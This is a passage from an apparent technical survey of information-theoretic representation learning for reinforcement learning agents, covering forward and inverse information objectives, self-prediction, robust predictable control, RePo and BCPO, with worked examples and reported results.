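Each objective is a difference between two uncertainties. Forward information, for example, equals H(Z_next) − H(Z_next | Z, A). Giving every state the same code would make the next code perfectly predictable, but it would also reduce H(Z_next) to zero. An encoder therefore scores highest when its codes vary a lot but predictably.

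Inverse information equals H(A|Z) − H(A|Z, Z_later). Maximizing it trains the encoder to record what the agent's actions change, which in the catcher game is the paddle. This objective is attractive for learning a small representation because it seems to leave out the background.

### Why forward information is enough

Suppose the data cover every state and action. An encoder that keeps the whole state S scores I(S_next; S, A). By the data processing inequality, no encoder can score higher. Any encoder that reaches the maximum therefore satisfies

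I(Z_next; Z, A) = I(S_next; S, A)

By the same inequality, I(S_next; Z, A) lies between these two quantities, so it equals both. The chain rule then gives

I(S_next; S | Z, A) = I(S_next; S, A) − I(S_next; Z, A) = 0

Given the code and the action, the current state provides no further information about the next state. So if two states share a code, each action leads from both of them to the same next states with the same probabilities. Their returns from the next step onwards then have the same distribution under any reward function of the state, and their action values are equal. Rakelly and colleagues reach this conclusion slightly differently, by showing that the code is as informative about the future return as the state is.

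By the same argument, the encoder can discard the television in the robot's room if it shows a random frame at every step, because the current frame doesn't help to predict what happens next. If the television shows a film, each frame helps to predict the next one, so an encoder that discards the film can't reach the maximum.

### Two turns to the city

The state-only objective fails because it omits the action. Rakelly (2022), in an article of the same title, illustrates this with a car driving to a city. From the start, turning left and turning right lead to different junctions. At either junction, the car must turn the opposite way from its last turn to reach the city. To complete the example, suppose that a wrong second turn brings the car back to the start, that turning left or right from the city leads to the same two junctions, and that the data come from a driver who turns at random.

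Merging the two junctions does not change the state-only score. With all four places separate, the next place has 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the current place removes 1 bit. After the merger, the next code has only 1.5 bits of uncertainty. But a car at the start or in the city always goes to a junction next, and the code no longer records which one, so the uncertainty that remains after reading the current code also falls, from 1 bit to 0.5. The state-only score is therefore still 1 bit, and the state-only objective cannot distinguish the two encoders. The forward score falls from 2 bits to 1, so the forward objective rules out the merger.

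A car that knows only that it is at a junction can't tell which way to turn. Rakelly and colleagues ran value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the values settle, on a four-state problem of this kind. With the merged representation it achieved a return of 0.5, against 1.0 for the original states. (In the version above, a driver who always turned left and then right would still arrive every time. But value iteration on the merged states has no reason to choose that habit, because both first turns lead to the same merged state, where each second turn succeeds half the time.)

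If the environment and the policy that collects the data are both deterministic, the state determines the action. Leaving out the action therefore loses no information, and the state-only objective is sufficient.

### A traffic light

The counterexample for inverse information uses a variable the agent cannot control. In Rakelly's version, a driver approaching a traffic light can stop or go. Suppose the light is red or green with equal probability, and the reward is 1 for stopping at red or going at green and 0 otherwise.

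Suppose the encoder merges the two approaching states and so drops the colour of the light. The codes before and after the action still show what the driver did, because the car has either moved or not. If the driver chooses at random, the inverse score for this step is 1 bit with or without the colour. The forward score falls from 2 bits to 1, because the merged code no longer predicts whether the car will have passed a red light or a green one. A policy that acts on the merged code is right half the time. Rakelly and colleagues again report a return of 0.5 against 1.0 for their version of the problem.

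Requiring the code to also predict the current state's reward doesn't help, even though the reward depends on the colour, because the reward comes after the decision. Both approaching states have the same immediate reward, so a single code for both predicts it perfectly. The codes of the four outcomes can record the reward, but by then the driver has already chosen.

A stronger requirement, that the code predict the reward following each action, would separate red from green in this example, but not if the reward arrived one step later. The general remedy is model-sufficiency, which requires the code to predict both the reward and the next code.

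### What the encoders kept in the game

To see whether these failures occur with trained networks, Rakelly and colleagues collected 50,000 transitions of random play. They trained one encoder per objective on this data, froze it, and trained a policy on its codes with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They also tested a second version of the game, *catcher-grip*, in which the paddle is a gripper that must be open to catch the fruit. They repeated both games with ten coloured circles in the background, redrawn at random at every step.

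They then tried to decode the true game variables from each code. A high error means that the code has lost the variable.

| Variable | Objective | Error with a plain background | Error with random circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit, in catcher | Forward | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| Fruit, in catcher | Inverse | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Gripper, in catcher-grip | Forward | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Gripper, in catcher-grip | State-only | 0.46 | 0.5 |

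The inverse encoder recorded the paddle nearly as well as the forward encoder (errors of 0.15 and 0.1, respectively, on the plain background), but it did not record the fruit. The state-only encoder recorded the fruit and the agent's position but performed at about chance level on the gripper. A single action controls the gripper completely, so under random play the current state gives no information about whether it will be open later.

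In catcher with a plain background, policies trained on the inverse codes learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return. In catcher-grip, the best a policy with state-only codes could do was move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. Policies trained on forward codes did at least as well as those trained directly on the images. With the circles in the background, policies trained on the images did poorly in both games, and the gap between the forward codes and the insufficient ones widened. Rakelly and colleagues suggest that an objective that doesn't require the encoder to represent the fruit may lead it to represent background objects instead.

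The forward encoder's gripper errors are still fairly large, although in theory an encoder that maximised the objective would keep information about the gripper. The trained encoder evidently falls short of the maximum, but it retains enough to produce better policies.

Keeping the fruit doesn't lower the inverse score, so an encoder trained on that objective alone could have kept it. In the appendix to the June 2021 version of the paper, Rakelly and colleagues report that they therefore added a penalty on the information in the code and tuned it so that action prediction got no worse. The inverse encoder thus lost the fruit because they combined an insufficient objective with compression. The state-only encoder lost the gripper without any such penalty.

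The same appendix tests other explanations for the poor returns. In one experiment, the researchers trained the value network to copy near-optimal action values instead of learning them by trial and error. Policies based on insufficient codes still did worse, even though the average error in the values was about the same for all codes. The researchers suspect that small errors in a few states change the agent's behaviour a lot.

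They also animated the circles so that they bounced around the screen. This made the circles predictable, whereas the forward objective lets the encoder drop circles that are redrawn independently at every step. In catcher, the forward codes still supported a good policy and the inverse codes still did not. But the researchers warn that a more complex background could use up a forward encoder's limited capacity, so that it fails to encode the fruit. The circles behaved the same way in training and use in all of these tests, so the tests don't measure robustness to a distractor shift.

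### Relevant variables that nothing predicts

The guarantee for forward information has a gap, which Rakelly and colleagues describe in a footnote to the June version. Their proof assumes that the reward depends only on the state. Suppose instead that a lamp turns red or green at random at every step, and the agent earns a point for pressing the button of the same colour. The colour decides which action is best but predicts nothing about the next state, so the forward objective lets the encoder discard it. (If the observation included the agent's score, the colour would help to predict the next score, and the encoder would have to keep it.)

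Pendharkar (2026) tested a problem of this kind in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*. The observation is a 12-by-12-pixel image. A new coin flip sets the value of a small patch in one corner at every step, while the rest of the image is a pattern that moves predictably. The agent earns a reward when its action matches the patch. Pendharkar trained the same encoder network with several objectives and then checked whether a linear classifier could read the patch's value from the code.

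With data from random actions, the classifier reached only 51 to 52% accuracy (chance is 50%) under four predictive objectives that did not use the reward. These included a plain JEPA, a JEPA that also received the action, and an encoder trained to recover actions. Increasing the plain JEPA's code from 16 numbers to 1,024 raised accuracy only to 56%, so the code's small size was not the cause.

An encoder trained to reconstruct the image kept the patch perfectly, but in companion tests it also kept features that had no effect on the reward. Adding reward prediction to the JEPA raised the accuracy to 100% for relevant features and left it near chance for irrelevant ones. Having rewards on only 5% of the transitions was enough to reach 100%, while 2% gave an accuracy of 77%.

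These tests are small and synthetic. The plain JEPA and the version that received the action also lost features that the agent controlled, so exogeneity alone can't explain their failures. In theory, the forward information objective requires the encoder to keep a feature that the agent's actions switch on and off. An encoder trained with a practical loss can therefore discard features that the information objective resembling that loss would keep.

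The policy that collects the data can also change what an inverse encoder keeps. When most of the recorded actions were correct, Pendharkar's inverse encoder retained the patch perfectly. Rakelly and colleagues also tried data from an optimal policy in catcher, but their inverse encoder still lost the fruit, probably because the paddle's movement reveals the action in catcher, whereas the patch is the only clue to the action in Pendharkar's images.

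### How self-prediction chooses what to keep

A JEPA belongs to a family of methods called latent self-prediction. They train an encoder Φ together with a predictor P, which maps the current code to the next one, and minimise the squared error

‖ P(Φ(s)) − Φ(s_next) ‖²

An encoder that gives every state the same code makes the next code perfectly predictable, but it is useless. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* why training need not produce such an encoder. They analyse a linear encoder with a predictor that learns much faster than the encoder. Each encoder update holds the next code fixed as the target (stop-gradient). In this setting, the encoder's features rotate together during training while their lengths and the angles between them stay the same, so features that start out different can't all become constant.

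For a fixed policy with a symmetric transition matrix, Tang and colleagues prove that training rotates the features towards those that capture the most about the transitions. These are the eigenvectors of the matrix with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. An eigenvector is a pattern over states, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the pattern remains after one step. Training can stall at other points, so the features may not converge to these eigenvectors.

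Suppose the charging dock switches sides with probability 0.3 at each step, and the television switches between two channels with probability 0.05. The eigenvalue is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4 for the dock's side and 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9 for the channel. A constant pattern always has eigenvalue 1. An encoder with room for two features will therefore tend to keep the constant and the channel, and lose the dock's side. A coin flip has eigenvalue 0, so a variable like Pendharkar's patch is among the first the encoder drops.

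This calculation doesn't use the reward. Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, extend the analysis to some transition matrices that aren't symmetric. Their model of a distraction is essentially the television in the factored MDP. They conclude that self-prediction is a good auxiliary task when the encoder also learns from value estimates, but that predicting observations generally gives better features when used alone. Their experiments on simplified Atari games only partly match the theory.

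These analyses assume a fixed policy and, much like the state-only objective, leave the action out of the prediction. Practical algorithms usually include it. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the theory to that case and finds that training with the action leads to different representations than training without it.

### Can an encoder keep enough and discard more?

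The forward objective is sufficient, but it keeps every irrelevant variable that is predictable, which makes it a poor way to gain robustness through compression. Rakelly and colleagues ask whether, without further assumptions about the MDP or the reward, an encoder could discard more and still be sufficient. They conjecture in the June version that it could not, but leave the question open in the final version.

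Much of the answer follows from the Bellman equation. Count the return from the next reward onwards, as their proof does, and let W(s') be the reward for reaching s' plus the discounted best return from there. Then

Q*(s,a) = Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) W(s')

Any function W of the state can be the optimal value function, because the reward r(s) = W(s) − γ max_a Σ_s' p(s'|s,a) W(s') makes it so. If an action has different next-state probabilities in two states, some reward function gives it different values in those states. An encoder that is value-sufficient for every reward function can therefore merge two states only if every action has the same next-state probabilities in both. Such an encoder has to keep the film on the television, since a later task might reward the robot for leaving the room when the film ends.

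The smallest representation that maximises forward information is not always the smallest sufficient one. Suppose the robot has an indicator light that shows which way it last turned and affects nothing else. The light's current colour doesn't change the probability of any next state, so a sufficient encoder can drop it. But the action predicts the light's next colour, so including the light generally raises the forward score. Even so, no encoder can drop the film without some restriction on the reward.

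Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, study encoders that learn with a particular reward. They call model-sufficient representations self-predictive. They prove that an encoder doesn't need a separate reward predictor if it already supports the optimal action values Q and predicts the next code, because the expected reward is then

Q(z,a) − γ E[ max_a' Q(z',a') ]

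An algorithm that learns values can therefore aim for model-sufficiency by adding one loss. An encoder trained this way can discard the film, because the robot's position alone predicts both the reward and the next position. But an encoder that keeps the whole state also meets these conditions, so the conditions allow compression but don't require it.

Ni and colleagues tested this approach on simulated walking robots by adding between 16 and 256 dimensions of random noise to the observations. As the noise grew, encoders that predicted the next code deteriorated less than encoders that predicted the next observation. Encoders trained on values alone did worst, although their training didn't require predicting the noise. All the methods deteriorated badly on a four-legged robot with 128 noise dimensions. The noise was independent at each step, so these tests don't show how well the encoders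 would work with a predictable distractor such as a film.

The ranking changed in 20 grid-world tasks where observations were clean and rewards came only on success. Encoders that predicted observations learned fastest on average, followed by those that predicted codes, and encoders trained on values alone again came last. When rewards are rare and there is little to filter out, predicting more of the observation gives the encoder more to learn from.

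## Robust predictable control: charging the policy for every bit

Training an encoder to maximise forward information does not push it to drop a distractor it can predict, such as a film on the robot's television. *Robust Predictable Control* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) instead subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward for every bit the agent takes from its observations, so the agent should take in only information that raises its reward by more than the penalty. Whether the agent then drops the film depends on how the method counts bits.

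### Putting a price on information

The charge comes from the information bottleneck, which picked out the smallest sufficient code in the example with eight backgrounds. Because H(Y|Z) = H(Y) − I(Z;Y), and the encoder has no effect on H(Y), the objective in that example amounts to minimising

β I(Z;O) − I(Z;Y)

With eight backgrounds, I(Z;O) is easy to calculate. With camera images it isn't, because it depends on p(z), the distribution of codes over all the images the agent might see. The variational information bottleneck (VIB) replaces p(z) with a prior r(z), a distribution that the designer can write down. The two versions differ by a single term:

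I(Z;O) = E_o[ KL( p(z|o) ‖ r(z) ) ] − KL( p(z) ‖ r(z) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right is an upper bound on the information, and training can minimise that term instead.

The tightness of the bound depends on the prior. Suppose the code takes two values equally often and the observation determines which, so the code contains 1 bit of information. If the prior gives each value a probability of one half, the bound is also 1 bit. If the prior gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%, the bound rises to ½ log₂(1/0.9) + ½ log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.74 bits, which overstates the information in the code.

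The usual prior is a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension, because the divergence then has a simple formula. It doesn't suit every task. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), adding this penalty to a small robot policy lowered its success rate on LIBERO, a benchmark of manipulation tasks. A hard limit on the number of visual tokens, the vectors that carry image information to the rest of the policy, raised average success from 83.2% to 97.0%. The policy also filled those tokens according to its instructions, so the limit may not explain the whole gain. (*Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) likewise relies on limited capacity and doesn't penalise extra information.)

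### Catching a ball in front of a new wall

Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, applied a bottleneck to simulated robots. Their policy computes a code Z_t from the previous code and the new observation, and chooses its action from the code. Training minimises

β E[total cost] + Σ_t I(S_t;Z_t)

where S_t is the true state, for example the positions and velocities of a robot and a ball. Here β multiplies the cost, so a smaller β means stronger compression.

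In their simplest test, a robot moves along a line between a wall and a pit of lava and has to stop 3 metres from the wall. A standard policy drives the robot straight to the goal, relying on its position sensor. The policy with a bottleneck first drives the robot into the wall, wherever it started, and then out to the goal. Touching the wall establishes the robot's position, so the policy hardly needs the sensor. When the variance of the sensor noise rose from 0.0001 to 1, the standard policy's average cost rose from 31 to 172, while the bottleneck policy's rose from 36 to 37.

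In the second test, a robot with a camera has to catch a ball in front of a red brick wall. Pacelli and Majumdar trained both policies with this wall and then changed its texture. The cost is roughly 100 times the distance in metres by which the robot misses the ball.

| Wall texture | Cost of the standard policy | Cost with a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Training wall | 8.7 | 18.6 |
| New texture 1 | 182.1 | 122.7 |
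| New texture 2 | 214.3 | 79.9 |
| New texture 3 | 138.7 | 26.6 |
| New texture 4 | 95.4 | 28.1 |
| New texture 5 | 82.0 | 37.0 |
| New texture 6 | 208.5 | 166.4 |
| New texture 7 (reddish) | 9.2 | 14.9 |

The bottleneck lowered the cost on six of the seven new textures but raised it in training and on the one texture that resembled the training wall. On textures 1, 2 and 6, the robot still missed by 0.8 to 1.7 metres. The policy with a bottleneck started from the standard policy's solution and trained for longer, which may account for some of the difference.

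The objective does not penalize the policy for depending on the texture. The wall isn't part of S_t, and because it never changed during training, the code couldn't hold any information about it. Pacelli and Majumdar argue instead that a policy that uses less information from its observations is closer to open-loop control, in which the agent acts without observing, so changes in the observations can harm its performance less.

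They support this with a theorem that bounds the expected cost in a new environment by the information in the code plus a measure of risk in training, which reflects both the average cost and its variability. The theorem applies only if the distribution of states, codes and actions stays close to the training distribution, within a KL divergence proportional to the information in the code. Compression therefore lowers the bound but also narrows the range of changes it covers. They acknowledge that the bound also needs an overestimate of the information, whereas their neural estimator gives an underestimate.

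A third test varied something that the objective does penalize the policy for using. A robot arm had to lift a mug, whose angle matters little because the mug is nearly symmetrical. When the angle varied more widely than in training, the failure rate rose from 10.7% to 18.2% for the standard policy and from 9.4% to 13.2% for the policy with the bottleneck. When the position, which does matter, varied more widely, both policies failed about 36% of the time.

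### A refund for what the agent predicted

Pacelli and Majumdar's objective charges for the state afresh at every step. A robot that rolls across the room at a steady speed incurs the full charge for its position each time, although it could have worked out most of it from the last one. Robust predictable control (RPC) limits the information in the whole sequence instead:

maximise E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t,a_t) ]

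subject to I( s_1, s_2, … ; z_1, z_2, … ) ≤ C

Here s_t is what the agent observes, z_t is its code, and C is the average amount of information allowed per episode.

Eysenbach and colleagues bound this information with a prior that the agent learns. The prior m(z'|z,a) predicts the next code from the last code and action, before the next observation arrives. The encoder φ(z'|s') then produces the code from the observation itself. Moving the limit into the reward gives

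r + λ ( log m(z'|z,a) − log φ(z'|s') )

where λ is the price of information. The term with φ charges for specifying the new code, and the term with m refunds the part that the agent had already predicted. Averaged over codes, the net charge is λ times the KL divergence of the encoder's distribution from the predicted one.

If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation σ, this divergence is

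(μ_φ − μ_m)² / (2σ²)

nats, where μ_φ and μ_m are the two means and a nat is about 1.44 bits. A perfect prediction costs nothing. A prediction that is off by one standard deviation costs 0.5 nats, and one that is off by two costs 2 nats. With a code of several dimensions, the charges add up. The agent can also reduce the charge by making its codes vaguer. If σ doubles, the same error costs a quarter as much.

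A learned prior can greatly reduce the penalty. Suppose the robot stands still at position 3 and the encoder reports this with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under a standard normal prior, the penalty is ½(3² + 0.1² − 1 − ln 0.1²) ≈ 6.3 nats at every step. Under a learned prior that predicts the code's distribution exactly, it is zero. Only the first code of an episode is always penalized under the standard normal prior, because it has no predecessor.

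RPC trains the encoder, the prior and the policy together, using an extension of soft actor-critic. The value estimate Q includes future information penalties. It takes the full observation as input, because only the policy is subject to the information limit. The penalty's weight, λ, rises when the average penalty exceeds the limit and falls when it is below.

### How the charge changes behaviour

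Because the information penalty is part of the reward, the agent can also reduce it by going where its predictions are accurate. Suppose one route earns 10 points and needs 8 nats of information, while another earns 8 points and needs 2 nats. With a penalty of λ points per nat, the routes are worth 10 − 8λ and 8 − 2λ, so the agent takes the second route once λ exceeds 1/3.

In two driving simulations by Eysenbach and colleagues, limiting the bits a policy could use changed how it drove. When the agent could overtake by using the lane for oncoming traffic, tighter limits led to less overtaking. When it had to stay in its lane, it used more bits whenever another car was within 15 metres, and the compressed policy learned to stay more than 30 metres away. A simulated walking robot needed the most bits when its feet touched the ground, so the compressed policy took longer steps.

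The price also affects how accurately the code records relevant variables. Take the lamp whose random colour, red or green, decides which button earns a point. Unlike the forward objective, RPC gives the encoder a reason to keep the colour. But nothing predicts the colour, so recording it exactly costs 1 bit at every step. If the code is right with probability q, the agent's net reward per step is

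q − λ( 1 − H(q) )

where λ is now the price per bit and H(q) is the uncertainty about the colour, in bits, that remains after reading the code. This is largest when q/(1 − q) = 2^(1/λ). At a price of 0.1 points per bit, the best code is right 99.9% of the time. At 0.5 points it is right only 80% of the time.

The code that maximises the modified reward therefore need not be control-sufficient for the original reward. Eysenbach and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is lower reward on the training task, and they doubt this can be avoided.

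### What the limit guarantees

If the agent uses few bits from its observations, its predictions nearly match what it observes, so it should perform almost as well without new observations. Eysenbach and colleagues make this precise by comparing the ordinary policy, which encodes every observation, with an open-loop policy that uses its own prediction after each action instead.

Both policies run in the same environment and turn codes into actions in the same way. When we compare the probability of an entire episode under each, everything cancels except the source of the codes. The KL divergence between the two distributions of episodes is therefore the total information charge, which is at most C nats. Pinsker's inequality says that two distributions with divergence C can disagree about the probability of any event by at most √(C/2). If returns lie between 0 and R_max, this gives

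open-loop return ≥ ordinary return − R_max √(C/2)

The bound is informative only if C is below 2 nats for the whole episode. With γ = 0.99, Eysenbach and colleagues calculate that the average must stay below 0.02 nats per step, or about 0.03 bits. Their experiments allow between 0.1 and 10 bits per step. At 0.1 bits, the bound permits a loss of about 1.9 R_max, which is more than the total reward the agent can obtain, so it gives no guarantee for the policies they tested.

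"Robust Predictable Control" proves two more results. The first is that if all rewards are positive, a version of the objective that uses the logarithms of the rewards gives a lower bound on the open-loop return. The second bounds the probability that the policy's return on a sampled environment differs much from its average return, and this bound is tighter when the policy uses fewer bits. The second result assumes that training and test environments come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover a distractor shift.

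### Returns at the same bit rate

*Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) had already put a penalty for information in the reward, using a fixed prior. Its agents trained on three random mazes and then learned a fourth. With a tight bottleneck, they reached a near-optimal average reward of 0.9 about twice as fast as agents without one, while a loose bottleneck made almost no difference.

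Eysenbach and colleagues used this method as one of their baselines. They compared methods at equal bit rates on four control tasks with numerical observations and two with images, and RPC earned the highest return on almost all. On a simulated two-legged walker with 0.3 bits per observation, RPC scored 3,562, a bottleneck with a recurrent network scored 1,978, and the methods with a fixed prior scored around 530. The paper's summary reports an advantage of up to five times over a standard bottleneck, but RPC's score on this task is nearly seven times that of the fixed-prior methods.

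The same study includes several tests of robustness:

- **Missing observations.** The researchers deleted each observation at random with a fixed probability, and RPC substituted its own prediction. All methods did about equally well with nothing missing, but RPC did better when a larger share was missing. None of the methods had trained with missing observations.
- **Attacks.** An adversary made small changes either to the physical state of a four-legged robot or to its observations. Policies that used fewer bits earned more under attacks on the observations. When the adversary changed the physical state, agents that used 3 or more bits flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright.
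- **Changed physics.** Compressed policies coped better with heavier bodies and less friction. The changes were much larger than in earlier work, because standard policies already handled smaller ones.

In the transfer experiments, RPC first learned to push an object with a robot arm. A second procedure then solved new tasks by choosing one or two codes, each of which the learned prior extended into a long sequence of actions. On three new tasks, this was much faster than learning from scratch, but learning from scratch eventually gave better results on a task with a wall in the way.

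These tests support the claim that compressed policies depend less on each observation. They are weaker evidence of robustness to distractors, because mass and friction are relevant variables, and a missing observation removes relevant readings as well as irrelevant ones. The attack on observations is the closest to a distractor shift, since it leaves the true state unchanged, but it alters readings of the robot's own body.

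### Distractors that cost almost nothing

RPC does not charge for bits it can predict, which makes it efficient but also weakens its effect on predictable distractors. Suppose a television shows one of 1,000 frames at random at every step. An encoder that records the frame is charged log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits each time, or about 1,000 bits over an episode of 100 steps. Now suppose the television shows a film with the same frames in a fixed order, starting at a random point. The encoder is still charged about 10 bits for the first frame, but that frame determines the other 99, so they add nothing and the average charge falls to about 0.1 bits per step.

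Dropping the film still saves those 10 bits, so the exact optimum leaves it out. But the pressure to drop it is a hundred times weaker, so a real training run may fail to remove it. An agent that keeps the film can come to depend on it, and the training penalty doesn't limit the damage if someone puts on another film.

Zhu, Gadipudi and colleagues (2023), in *RePo*, apply a related penalty inside a world model, which is a learned model that predicts future codes. Their starting point is Dreamer, an agent that learns a policy inside such a model. Dreamer also trains its codes to reconstruct the camera image, which gives it a reason to store the background. RePo drops the reconstruction and keeps two requirements:

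maximise E[ Σ_t log q(r_t|z_t) ]

subject to E[ Σ_t KL( p(z_t+1|z_t,a_t,o_t+1) ‖ m(z_t+1|z_t,a_t) ) ] ≤ ε

The first line requires the code to predict the reward. The second limits how far the new observation can move the code from the model's prediction, as in RPC. Unlike RPC's encoder, this one also receives the previous code and action, so it can carry information forward from earlier observations. The policy learns afterwards from sequences the model generates and isn't penalized for using information, so training doesn't push it to change its behaviour to save bits.

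Zhu and colleagues argue that matching the prediction forces RePo's code to leave out distractors because these "are not predictable". The argument covers static on a television screen, which is unpredictable, but not a film, even though their definition of a distractor includes a television show with its own dynamics. RePo therefore has the same weakness as RPC when the distractor is a film.

They tested the method in simulations with distractors and on a real robot that navigated past noisy televisions, and they report that it handles much more visual variation than earlier methods. But they found that the encoder is not invariant when the appearance changes greatly. This fits the earlier argument that measuring information on the training images is no guide to unfamiliar ones. To address the problem, they retrain only the visual encoder in the new environment, mostly without rewards, until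 its outputs fall within the range that the rest of the system was trained on.

### When the relevant variable is hidden

A single observation may not reveal everything that matters. For example, a robot carrying a load of unknown weight has to infer the weight from the results of its movements. In *Observations Meet Actions*, Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025) study such problems. A hidden context C, such as the weight, stays fixed during an episode. An encoder turns a window O of recent states and actions into a code Z, and the policy acts on the current state together with Z.

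They distinguish several kinds of sufficiency:

- The code is *observation-sufficient* if I(C;Z) = I(C;O), so it has lost nothing the window reveals about the context.
- It is *weakly control-sufficient* if some policy that uses it attains the best return available to an agent that knows the context.
- It is *strongly control-sufficient* if each action has the same optimal value given the code as it has given the true context.

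The last two correspond closely to control-sufficiency and value-sufficiency, with the context as the part of the state that the encoder has to supply.

Gu and colleagues connect them through a result on value alignment. If a code is weakly control-sufficient, and the state and code together have the Markov property, then

Q*(s,a,z) = E[ Q*(s,a,C) | Z = z ]

Suppose the code merges a light load with a heavy one, and lifting slowly is worth 6 with the light load and 4 with the heavy one. If both loads are equally likely, the value given the code is 5. In general, the average on the right can be too high, because it is computed as if the agent will know the context from the next step on. Weak control-sufficiency removes this error, since a policy without that knowledge already does as well as possible.

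The average still depends on how often each context occurs. If 80% of loads are heavy, the average falls from 5 to 4.4, although the physics of each load hasn't changed. Gu and colleagues prefer strong control-sufficiency partly for this reason. They prove that a code has this property if it is both observation-sufficient and weakly control-sufficient, provided that the window identifies the context without error. But such a code also identifies the context without error, so it keeps any details of the context that make no difference to the policy.

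### Does observation sufficiency remove nuisances?

An encoder that copies the whole window satisfies Gu and colleagues' definition of observation sufficiency exactly, so the definition does not remove sensor noise and other nuisances, as they write that it does. Only the separate penalty β I(Z;O) encourages the encoder to remove anything. The copy is also a counterexample to their claim that a code is observation-sufficient if and only if it minimises the bottleneck objective, since it is sufficient but generally has a higher penalty than necessary.

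They also claim that strong control-sufficiency implies observation sufficiency. The proof assumes that contexts with different transitions have different optimal values somewhere. This assumption fails if, for example, two cars differ only in how the radio responds to its dial. Every action has the same value in both cars, so the code can merge them and stay strongly control-sufficient while losing information about the context.

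The converse also fails, as Gu and colleagues show. In their example, one action earns 1 and the other −1, the context decides which is which, and a cue indicates the context. If the cue is right 90% of the time, a representation that copies it is observation-sufficient. But the best policy using that representation earns only 0.8 on average, while an agent that knows the context earns 1, because no encoder can recover information missing from the window.

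A more serious problem affects the second part of the paper's Lemma 1, on what happens when an encoder discards information. Suppose there are N equally likely contexts, and δ is the smallest possible error rate in guessing the context from the window. The lemma states that if the code loses ε bits about the context, the error rate rises to at least δ + ε / log₂ N. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, which relates error to information:

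error ≥ 1 − ( I(C;Z) + 1 ) / log₂ N

The right-hand side shrinks as I(C;Z) grows, so proving a minimum error rate requires an upper bound on I(C;Z). The proof uses a lower bound instead.

A small example shows that the statement itself is false. Suppose there are two equally likely contexts and a cue that indicates one of them. Half the time the cue is right with probability 90%, and half the time with probability 60%, and the window also shows which probability applies. The best guess is always to follow the cue, which gives an error rate of (10% + 40%) / 2 = 25%. If the code keeps the cue but drops its reliability, information about the context falls from 0.28 bits to 0.19, a loss of about 0.09 bits, so the lemma implies an error rate of at least 34%. But the best guess is still to follow the cue, so the error rate stays at 25%.

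The lost information would matter if the agent could wait for a second cue whenever the first was unreliable. I(C;Z) measures how much information about the context the encoder keeps, but whether losing a bit hurts performance depends on the decisions the agent has to make.

### BCPO and robots of unfamiliar weight

The algorithm in the same paper, Bottlenecked Contextual Policy Optimization (BCPO), doesn't depend on the faulty step. It trains the encoder to minimise

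β KL( q(z|o) ‖ N(0,1) ) − Î(C;Z)

where N(0,1) is the standard normal prior in each dimension and Î is an estimate of the information about the context. The estimate comes from contrastive learning, which makes codes from the same context similar and codes from different contexts dissimilar. Training therefore needs to know which windows share a context. A soft actor-critic policy then learns from the state and the code, with several encoder updates before each round of policy updates. The encoder learns from recent data only, because older data come from policies that behaved differently.

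Gu and colleagues tested BCPO on six simulated control tasks. They multiplied the masses of body parts (and, for the cart-pole, the length of the pole) by a factor between 0.75 and 2 in training and between 0.5 and 2.5 in testing, so 62.5% of test episodes used a factor within the training range. They compared BCPO with seven other methods, including one that gives the policy the whole window without compression and one that relies on domain randomisation alone.

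| Task | Numbers in the state | BCPO | Uncompressed window | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 5 | 365 | 419 | 384 |
| Hopper | 11 | 1,234 | 1,477 | 1,266 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 1,652 | 1,742 | 1,716 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 3,129 | 2,178 | 2,449 |
| Ant | 105 | 1,965 | 102 | 1,686 |
| Humanoid | 348 | 2,106 | 698 | 2,018 |

In Gu and colleagues' results, BCPO comes first on only three of the six tasks (HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid), although they write that it dominates five. Its lead is small on Humanoid, where the next-best method scored 2,080. The uncompressed window did best on CartPole and Hopper but failed badly on Ant and Humanoid, where ten steps of history make a very large input. In these tests, compression mainly helped when the policy would otherwise have had too many inputs to learn from.

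Raising β gradually during training gave the best results. A low β at the start helped the policy learn quickly, and a higher β later improved the final return.

The researchers also varied the factor from 0.1 to 5, far beyond the training range, and report that BCPO's return fell smoothly rather than collapsing at the edge of that range. A robot's weight affects which actions are best, so this is evidence that the agent can cope with new values of a relevant variable. The background didn't change in any of these tests.

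Later work on hidden contexts suggests that an explicit penalty on information may not always be necessary. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) considers contexts that combine a discrete mode, such as whether a robot's motors run in reverse, with continuous variation within each mode. Its encoder is trained only to help predict the next state. The paper argues that this objective, together with constraints on the network's architecture, can approximate a bottleneck that keeps the mode and compresses the variation within it.

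## Denoised MDPs and their successors: world models that separate signal from noise

Robust predictable control gives an agent only a weak incentive to discard a film it can predict. Another family of methods lets the agent model the film but makes it store the film in a separate part of its internal state that the policy never reads. Most of these methods modify Dreamer, the world-model agent that RePo also builds on.

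### Why Dreamer models the background

Fu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Task Informed Abstractions*, describe Dreamer's world model as four components:

- The encoder p(z_t|z_t−1,a_t−1,o_t) computes the current code from the previous code, the last action and the new image.
- The transition model m(z_t|z_t−1,a_t−1) predicts the same code without the image.
- The reward model q(r_t|z_t) predicts the reward from the code.
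- The decoder q(o_t|z_t) reconstructs the image from the code.

All four learn together from recorded experience, by maximising

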